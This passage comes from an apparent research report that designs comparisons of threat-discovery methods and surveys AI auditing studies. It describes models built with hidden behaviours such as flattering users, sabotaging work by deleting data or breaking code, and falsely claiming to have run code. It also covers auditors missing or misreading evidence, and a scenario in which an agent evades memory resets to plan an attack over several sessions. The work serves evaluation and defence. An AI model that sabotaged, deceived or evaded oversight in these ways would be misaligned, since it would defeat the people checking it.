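The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0 per cent with the best set-up. In that set-up, a second language model wrote a wide variety of texts for the target model to continue, and the investigator read the results.

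This comparison of methods is much larger than any that people have made with human teams, but the averages leave out a lot. Petri, an automated tool that puts models through a set of test scenarios, lowered the success rate slightly, to 30.9 per cent, but also changed which behaviours the investigator found.

| Planted behaviour | Ordinary chat | With Petri's results |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
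| Withholding information to protect animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

Organisers would have concluded that Petri was a great help if they had planted only the first behaviour, and the opposite if they had planted only the second.

Results also depend on how organisers plant the flaw. Across all the set-ups, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. So a company that tested tools only on the easy models would probably buy one that doesn't help with the hard ones. The 896 investigations alone can't settle this kind of question, because they cover only 14 behaviours.

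Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could turn up good evidence without helping the investigator. In one case, Petri's summaries described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. This was the planted behaviour, but the investigator wrongly concluded that it was flattery. Similarly, an STPA might contain every fact needed to see a pathway while the analysts draw the wrong conclusion, so a comparison has to score what teams report, not what could be inferred from their diagrams.

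Organisers have to check that each plant is really there, because one that doesn't work would count as a miss for every method. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, reused some of the AuditBench behaviours in smaller models. Before testing their own auditing technique, they screened the models for how clearly each one showed its planted behaviour, and kept seven. For a written brief, organisers can do the equivalent by asking a few specialists whether each planted pathway follows from the text.

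### Models with nothing planted

None of these exercises measures false alarms, because every model in them has a planted flaw, so an investigator who always reports a flaw will never be wrong about whether there is one. Including some models without a planted flaw would fix this.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor five models. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and two were benign. An automated agent first produced about 2,100 test conversations. Then Sam Bowman, a researcher who does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

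He classified all five models correctly, and put the probability of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each benign model. Someone guessing at random would get all five right one time in 32, or one time in ten if they knew there were three saboteurs. The result is unlikely to be luck, but five models are too few to give precise rates. Catching all three saboteurs is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 29 per cent, and raising no false alarms on two benign models is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 84 per cent.

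The saboteurs were also fairly easy to catch because they didn't try to hide what they were doing, and some misbehaved on tasks unrelated to Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues expect models that do only slightly poor work to be much harder to detect.

Working alone, the automated agent exposed only one of the three. It had flagged the right conversations for the other two, but lost this evidence when it condensed thousands of conversations into a summary. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself. A workshop can lose a pathway in the same way if someone raises it on the first morning but it never reaches the final list.

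An auditor can also report hidden behaviour when there is none. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a language model acting as auditor read 50 answers that an ordinary model, with no planted behaviour, gave to direct questions about hidden behaviour. The auditor correctly concluded that there was no hidden quirk only 8 per cent of the time. It usually claimed that the model was secretly trying to keep users engaged. With two other ways of prompting the ordinary model, the auditor was right about half the time.

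An accusation this vague would fit almost any model, just as "staff may rely too heavily on the agent" would fit almost any brief. Organisers could avoid rewarding such answers by writing two versions of the brief, one with the planted weakness and one in which the company has fixed it. If teams list the pathway equally often for both versions, they are probably repeating a familiar worry and shouldn't get credit for finding the planted weakness.

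### Inspecting a model and imagining a harm

Success in an auditing game doesn't show that the same people or methods would be good at listing harm pathways. An auditor can test guesses on the model itself. If they suspect that it flatters users, they can ask it to review a bad poem and see whether it praises the poem. Each failed guess takes a few minutes and narrows the search.

A team working from a brief can't test its ideas this way, especially ideas about people outside the model. It has to reason from the description and its own experience.

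The two tasks also require different answers. An auditor who reports that a model favours Russia's interests has finished the task, but a threat-discovery team would still have to work out who might rely on the model's advice, what decision they might take because of it, why nobody would notice and what harm would follow. A brief can also contain dozens of pathways, while each AuditBench model has one planted behaviour.

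In the auditing games, teams also knew or strongly suspected that something was wrong. Anthropic showed its teams an example. An ordinary workshop at an AI company starts with no such hint, and people may not search as hard when they think there may be nothing to find.

The test by Adamov and colleagues is closer to threat discovery, because the tools worked only from diagrams and descriptions. But it involved no human teams, and the planted flaws were in software. The audits are best seen as evidence that the design is practical, since they show that organisers can plant flaws, keep investigators blind, repeat the exercise and find clear differences between methods.

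### Planting false threats

Organisers can also plant false threats to test precision. They write threats that can't happen in the system, mix them with real ones and ask people to pick out the real ones.

Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, tested with 98 students in two countries whether a data flow diagram helps people tell real threats from fabricated ones. Students who also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order of messages between parts of a system, considered the data flow diagram more useful. But it made no significant difference to how well they judged the threats. A questionnaire alone would have recorded the favourable opinions but not whether the students judged threats any better.

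Including as many false threats as real ones also lets researchers distinguish good judgement from a tendency to accept any threat on the list. In the pilot by Mbaka and Tuma, students with both a diagram and a language model accepted 81 per cent of the real threats and 74 per cent of the bogus ones, so they could hardly tell the two apart. Students with neither aid accepted 74 per cent of the real threats and 31 per cent of the bogus ones.

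This method tests how people judge threats that somebody else has written. It doesn't directly measure the precision of a workshop or an STPA, whose teams write their own entries. Its best use in a comparison is probably to test the scorers. The organisers could slip known real and known false entries into the pool, see how many of each the scorers accept, and correct the teams' results:

True precision = (share of the team's entries accepted − share of false entries accepted) ÷ (share of real entries accepted − share of false entries accepted)

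If the scorers judge as well as the students with neither aid and accept 60 per cent of a team's entries, the team's precision is (60 − 31) ÷ (74 − 31), or about 67 per cent. If they judge like the students with both aids, the correction is useless, because raising the acceptance rate from 78 to 79 per cent would raise the implied precision from 57 to 71 per cent.

This check is still needed when a language model does the scoring. *New experimental design to capture bias using LLM to validate security threats* (2024) describes a pilot in which ChatGPT rated bogus threats as realistic even when the stated assumptions ruled them out. Current models are far more capable and may not make this mistake, but organisers can easily test for it by including some fabricated entries.

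Organisers could plant false leads in the brief to test the teams. They might write on one page that the agent can send email, and in an appendix that the mail server blocks every outside address. A team that reports a leak by email has overlooked the appendix, and the scorers can count the error without deciding what is plausible.

Most teams will also report pathways that nobody planted, and scorers shouldn't treat these as mistakes. *Sifting the Noise* (2026), a study of AI agents that filter false alarms from security scanners, acknowledges that its scoring counted an answer as wrong if the agent rightly rejected the reported flaw but noticed a different, real one in the same code. Unplanted pathways may be a comparison's most valuable results, so the organisers should leave them out of the recall figure and judge them separately.

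### Somebody already knew about every planted pathway

The main objection to this design is that organisers can plant only what they have already thought of. Companies use threat-discovery methods to find dangers that nobody has thought of, and a method could be good at finding known kinds of pathway but bad at finding new ones.

In an invented example, a system has 100 real pathways, 60 of a familiar kind and 40 of a new kind. A checklist finds 90 per cent of the familiar pathways and 5 per cent of the new ones. An open workshop finds 60 per cent of the familiar pathways and 40 per cent of the new ones.

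| | Familiar pathways found | New pathways found | Total | Recall on planted pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 54 | 2 | 56 | 90% |
| Workshop | 36 | 16 | 52 | 60% |

The two methods find about the same number of pathways, and the workshop finds eight times as many new ones, but the checklist appears far better if all the planted pathways are familiar. Nobody knows whether real methods differ this much, but the objection is serious because the design can't detect the problem.

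The results still have some value, because a method that misses half of the familiar pathways has failed at something a company needs. Many of the harms that developers worry about are familiar in outline, but the company still has to notice how they could happen in its own system. The weekend pathway at the start of this section involves nothing new, yet a real company could easily overlook it. Low recall on planted pathways is therefore a good reason to distrust a method, though high recall is a much weaker reason to trust one.

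Organisers can make planted pathways less familiar in at least three ways. One is to use real discoveries that haven't become public. For instance, when two outside researchers found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, the company could have given other teams a description of the system before anyone announced the results. Those teams couldn't have recited the answers, and the pathways wouldn't have been limited to what an organiser could imagine. *Sifting the Noise* took a step in this direction by including code samples from after its models' training data ended.

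Kane and colleagues did something similar with behaviour that nobody had planted. Other researchers had used a large search to find prompts that made one of Alibaba's Qwen models claim to have run code when it hadn't. The same search found no prompts that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained a small part of the model on examples of each behaviour, on the theory that a model learns a behaviour faster if it already has that behaviour. The model readily learned to fake running code but neither of the other behaviours, which matched the earlier search. But the technique needs examples of the suspected behaviour, so it can only confirm behaviours that researchers already suspect.

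Withheld discoveries are scarce, and each is usable only until it becomes public. A company also can't responsibly leave a dangerous flaw open during a study, so it would have to fix the flaw first and have the brief describe the old version. The more basic problem is that somebody found each one with some method, so the set can't include pathways that every current method misses. If a red team found them all, another red team will probably do well on them, because they are the kind of thing red teams find.

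The organisers could also run a pilot, record how many teams find each plant and grade the plants as easy, medium or hard. If a method's recall drops from 90 per cent on the easy plants to 20 per cent on the hard ones, the method seems unlikely to do well on pathways that are harder still. A method whose recall falls less would look more promising.

But AuditBench gives two reasons to be careful with this. The tools that helped on the easy models barely helped on the hardest ones, so a trend over the range that organisers can test may not continue beyond it. How hard something is to find may also depend on the method. The behaviour that protected animals was easy to find by chatting and considerably harder with Petri, while the reverse was true of agreeing with users who are wrong. If the pilot teams all hold workshops, the pilot will measure only how hard pathways are to find in a workshop.

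Organisers can also invent the whole system, including its equipment, rules and staff, and plant pathways that depend on those details. Anthropic's game used this idea on a small scale. Its organisers made up the 52 scoring mistakes, so the auditing teams could not recall them from the literature and had to investigate.

However, experts draw on what they know about real laboratories, criminals and companies, and much of that knowledge wouldn't apply in a fictional setting. The exercise could end up testing how carefully teams read and cross-check the brief, which would probably favour structured methods. The pathways would be new to the teams, but the organisers could still plant only dangers they were able to imagine, just as with a real company.

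## What comparison could be run now?

A first comparison could use 27 teams of three people, each spending three days on the same harmless brief, for a total of 243 person-days. Nine teams would hold an open workshop, nine would use STPA and nine would work through a taxonomy as a checklist. This illustrative design, assembled from the precedents in other fields, combines parallel teams with planted pathways. The results given for it below are invented.

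### A harmless brief

The brief describes an invented online shop that uses an AI agent to maintain its website's code. It names two losses, a leak of the shop's code and the deletion of customers' orders. Many people understand websites well enough to take part, and the organisers could publish every pathway afterwards.

The STPA teams can't draw a control structure unless the brief says who controls what. Mylius lists 14 people, programs and other parts of the system around his research agent, with a line or two on what each does. A similar list would work in the brief for the shop.

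The organisers could also base plants on his analysis. In one loss scenario, the company resets the agent's memory between tasks, but the agent stores information in small changes to files it is allowed to edit, so it can plan an attack over several sessions. To adapt this scenario, the organisers could write on one page that the shop resets the agent's memory after every task, and twenty pages later that the agent keeps a log of its past repairs.

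Twenty planted pathways like this one would favour STPA, since STPA produced the original. So three writers (perhaps a security engineer, a manager from an online shop and a hazard analyst) each draft ten pathways without knowing which methods the study will compare. A few specialists remove any that don't follow from the text. Six pilot teams, two per method, then analyse the brief, and the organisers use their results to choose eight easy, six medium and six hard pathways.

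### Three days per team

Participants must be willing to use any of the three methods. The organisers form the teams and sort them by experience into nine groups of three. They then draw lots within each group to assign one team to each method.

Each team gets a day of training in its method. This puts STPA at a disadvantage, because it probably takes a few weeks to learn. Recruiting people who already know STPA wouldn't solve the problem, since two-thirds of them would use the other methods and would still ask STPA's questions.

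Three days is also a short time, giving each team 72 working hours compared with an estimated 800 for the Google pilot. The brief names only two losses because, as Mylius notes, analysts can apply STPA to the most important losses first. Even so, the study would test a quick STPA by near-beginners. If STPA still did better, a company would have a good reason to try it, but a poor result would be weak evidence about what experienced analysts could do in five months.

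The workshop and checklist teams have to use all their hours too. Every team records when it adds each entry, so the organisers can see whether its list had stopped growing by the third afternoon. If the STPA teams spent two days on diagrams and were still adding a pathway every half-hour at the end, the deadline probably shortened their lists more than the other teams' lists.

No team may use a language model. If all 27 consulted the same one, they would share its blind spots, and their lists would be less independent.

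### Blind scoring

An editor who takes no part in the scoring rewrites every entry in the same plain format. Two panels of two people then separately score all the lists, without knowing which method produced each entry. If the panels rank the methods differently, the result is inconclusive.

The organisers fix the matching rules before any team starts. They write each planted pathway in three parts: a weakness, the safeguard it defeats and the resulting loss. An entry passes the lenient rule if it gives the weakness and the loss, and the strict rule if it gives all three. "The agent copies code into its repair log and later leaks it" passes only the lenient rule, because it omits the safeguard that the log defeats, the memory reset.

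The panels report recall of the planted pathways, precision, and the number of real, unplanted pathways that only one team found. Precision needs the most care, since almost any sensible threat is plausible. Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti suggest in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions* that a useful description pinpoints a design flaw and proposes a remedy, argues why the threat matters, and fits the system at hand. The panels could adopt the last requirement and reject any entry that would apply equally to every company with an AI agent. Requiring a remedy would be unfair to a workshop team that had found a real pathway but not yet worked out how to block it.

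### Size and cost

The study could reliably detect a difference in recall of about 25 points, given the 15-point standard deviation assumed earlier and the added chance variation from using only 20 plants. Comparing three methods also means making three pairwise comparisons, any of which could show a difference by chance. The organisers should therefore name one main comparison in advance, such as STPA against the workshop.

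The analysis accounts for only about half of the work.

| Task | Calculation | Expert days |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 27 teams × 3 people × 3 days | 243 |
| Training | 81 people × 1 day | 81 |
| Pilot, including training | 6 teams × 3 people × 4 days | 72 |
| Scoring | 1,080 entries × 4 scorers × 10 minutes | 90 |
| Rewriting entries | 1,080 entries × 5 minutes | 11 |
| Total | | 497 |

The table is based on an assumed average of 40 entries per team and leaves out the time needed to write the brief. At the earlier illustrative rate of $1,000 a day, the total is about half a million dollars.

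### One method wins on planted pathways, another on the rest

Suppose the study produced these results, shown as averages per team.

| | Workshop | STPA | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy plants found (of 8) | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Medium plants found (of 6) | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Hard plants found (of 6) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Planted recall | 45% | 70% | 50% |
| Entries reported | 40 | 45 | 35 |
| Precision | 75% | 60% | 80% |
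| Real, unplanted pathways | 21 | 13 | 18 |
| Real, unplanted pathways that no other team found | 7 | 3 | 1 |

STPA beats the workshop by 25 points on planted pathways, with a 95 per cent interval of about 6 to 44 points under the spread assumed above. STPA is therefore probably better at finding this kind of pathway, but its advantage could be small or very large. Of the five extra planted pathways that an average STPA team found, three were medium and only one was hard, so the lead may not extend to even harder pathways. The workshop and the checklist scored too closely to tell which is better.

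If STPA's lead disappeared under the lenient matching rule, that would mean the teams had noticed similar numbers of weaknesses and the STPA teams had described them more fully.

The workshop does better on unplanted pathways. People in an open discussion may remember something that isn't in the brief, such as a contractor who once took revenge on an employer, while STPA analysts work only from their diagram. Planted recall doesn't count these extra pathways, because it covers only those the organisers wrote into the brief.

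The workshop's lead could also come from one prolific team. If one workshop team reported 39 pathways that nobody else found and the other eight reported three each, the average would still be seven. The organisers can check whether chance could explain the lead by shuffling the method labels among the 27 teams thousands of times and counting how often a gap at least this large appears.

If all nine STPA teams found a real, unplanted pathway that no other team found, it would be excellent evidence for STPA, but it would add nothing to a score that counts only pathways found by a single team. The organisers should therefore also count unplanted pathways that several teams found with one method and no team found with any other method.

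The better method depends on what a company needs, so it shouldn't add these scores together to pick a winner. The results favour STPA for a company that mainly worries about overlooking familiar kinds of failure in a complicated system, and the workshop for one that wants to find dangers nobody has described. A company that can afford two teams may want to know whether to mix methods. To find out, the organisers can compare the pooled findings of the 36 possible pairs of workshop teams, the 36 pairs of STPA teams and the 81 mixed pairs.

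### Letting language models do the analysis

Language models could carry out all three methods hundreds of times for much less money. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that already uses them to carry out STPA. The tool creates an empty slot for each way each command could be unsafe, and the model has to fill the slot or explain why it doesn't apply. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

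Comparisons with human experts have been less encouraging. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) tested six tools that use language models to list threats. The study compared the 56 threat models they produced for two applications involving biometric authentication with four baselines representing the work of novices and experts. The tools did fairly poorly overall and were particularly weak on expert-level threats.

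Newer models may do better, but prompting is a more lasting problem for a comparison of methods. The study also found that the way a tool prompted its model mattered about as much as the model's reasoning ability. A model's "workshop" is only a prompt, so a better-written prompt could reverse the ranking of workshop and STPA.

In *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS compared expert workshops with a workflow in which a language model proposed hazards in stages and engineers checked its work. On a manufacturing case, the workflow produced better results than an off-the-shelf model and took less expert effort than traditional workshops, but its results were less complete than those of experts alone. The institute's article of the same name describes a related tool, in which an engineer approves the system description before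 the model lists any hazards, and afterwards removes duplicate and irrelevant entries. The comparison covered one limited case and can't show how a model would do without the engineers.

More recent models still have trouble with the part of the task that matters most here, describing the chain of events that makes up a harm pathway. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.5, scenarios in which a car's motor produces power that the driver didn't ask for. They compared the answers with references from workshops of certified safety engineers. The models usually identified nearly everyone at risk, but the best score for describing the chain of events was only 0.20 out of 1. The models often left out crucial details of the situation. The score may be a little harsh, since a model could describe a valid chain of events that differs from the engineers' version.

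The analyses would be cheap to run, but scoring their output would take a lot of work. If nine models ran three methods 20 times each and listed 40 pathways per run, one person would need about 450 working days to score all 21,600 entries. Wu and colleagues used another language model as the judge, and on a sample of 180 outputs its scores correlated closely with those of certified engineers (between 0.81 and 0.95, depending on what it was judging). But the judge was given the engineers' answers, and it would have no such reference for pathways that nobody had planted. Models do find such pathways. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* reports plausible threats that were missing from its validation data.

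Automatic matching can also distort the results. Tetteh and colleagues found that matching entries by shared words gave match rates 43 to 61 percentage points lower than matching them by meaning, because it missed many paraphrases. The organisers would have to choose the software in advance and check a sample of its decisions by hand.

### A hundred runs are not a hundred teams

Running one model 100 times gives a precise estimate of how well that model does with that prompt and brief. The runs aren't equivalent to 100 teams, because they all come from the same training and miss much the same threats. If a vengeful contractor never appears in the first 100 runs, another 100 are unlikely to include one.

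Using several models helps less than one might expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. When someone averages the forecasts of n equally correlated forecasters, they are worth this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and 100 would be worth only 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. More accurate models may not help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they tend to share more of their errors. On one of its datasets, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average.

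Shared errors do less damage when the aim is to list threat pathways. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84 per cent of questions correctly, worse than the best single model, at about 90 per cent. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98 per cent of the questions. A threat-discovery team can keep an answer that only one model gives, which a majority vote would discard. Several models together may therefore find considerably more pathways than one model would, provided somebody can tell the real ones from the false ones.

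Organisers can measure how much two models' failures overlap. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) pairs repeated runs of two models and, among pairs where at least one run is wrong, measures how often both give the same wrong answer. The equivalent for planted pathways is the share missed by both runs, out of those missed by at least one. If two models nearly always miss the same planted pathways, using both will find few more than using one.

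The number of models and briefs therefore matters more than the number of runs. Each of nine models could use all three methods on several briefs, with a few runs per combination to average out random variation. Unlike people in a crossover design, a model that starts every run afresh carries nothing over from one method to the next.

### Would the ranking hold for people?

A method that suits models might not suit human teams. People tire of working through hundreds of possible unsafe control actions and skip some, while software can make a model address every one. A workshop benefits from participants with different experience, but one model playing three participants brings the same training to each role. A checklist may add little for a model that has already read the taxonomy.

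Wu and colleagues found some evidence that structure can affect models in unexpected ways. Asking the models to write out their reasoning before answering generally made their descriptions of hazards worse. The share of risky cases that they wrongly placed in the class with no special safety requirements also rose from 15 to 41 per cent. Writing out their reasoning is unlikely to harm experienced engineers as much.

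The model version is still worth running because companies will probably use models for more of this work. Mylius argues that a systematic method makes this easier by dividing the analysis into small, clearly defined tasks. A company that plans to give those tasks to a model needs to know which method works best for models, whether or not the methods rank the same when people use them. The organisers could give models the same brief as the 27 human teams to find out how far the models' ranking holds for people.

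### Who could host and pay for it?

The best host depends on whether the study uses an invented system or a real one.

| Host | Access | Independence | Likely funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Good, since developers already share some evaluation details with institutes | Fairly high, but it needs developers' continued cooperation | Public budget |
| University group | Limited for real systems, sufficient for an invented one | High, unless it developed one of the methods | Research grants, perhaps with an industrial partner |
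| Developers' forum | Best access to staff and systems | Low, because the study could embarrass its members | Contributions from members |
| Insurer or auditor | Depends on what clients disclose | Mixed, because clients pay it but it loses money or reputation if it misses a danger | Its own business, if the results help it price or assess risk |

A university group seems the best choice for the first study, because a study of an invented shop needs no privileged access. A government institute would be better placed to repeat the study on a real AI agent. An insurer might have the strongest commercial reason to learn which method misses fewer threats, but for the same reason it might not share the answer with competitors.

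A developers' forum would be more useful as a partner in the comparison than as its host. Mylius suggests that developers could work with the Frontier Model Forum on common terms and system boundaries for STPA. The forum could also help recruit participants and check that the brief is realistic, while others did the scoring.

A project in Sweden shows how a university could combine industrial access with public funding. In *ThreMoLIA*, Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025) observe that there is no agreed benchmark for evaluating a threat model, and plan to build one. They also plan to compare their tool with an industrial partner's existing tools in the partner's own setting. The later test by Adamov and colleagues involved the telecoms company Ericsson. Sweden's innovation agency, Vinnova, and the KKS foundation supported the work. The weakness is that the researchers are testing their own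 tool, so people with no stake in any of the methods should score a comparison.

If 27 organisations each lent three people for four days, they would supply 324 of the 497 expert days. Instead of the full half-million dollars, a grant would then have to cover only the remaining 173 days, about $173,000 at the same rate, plus the cost of writing the brief.
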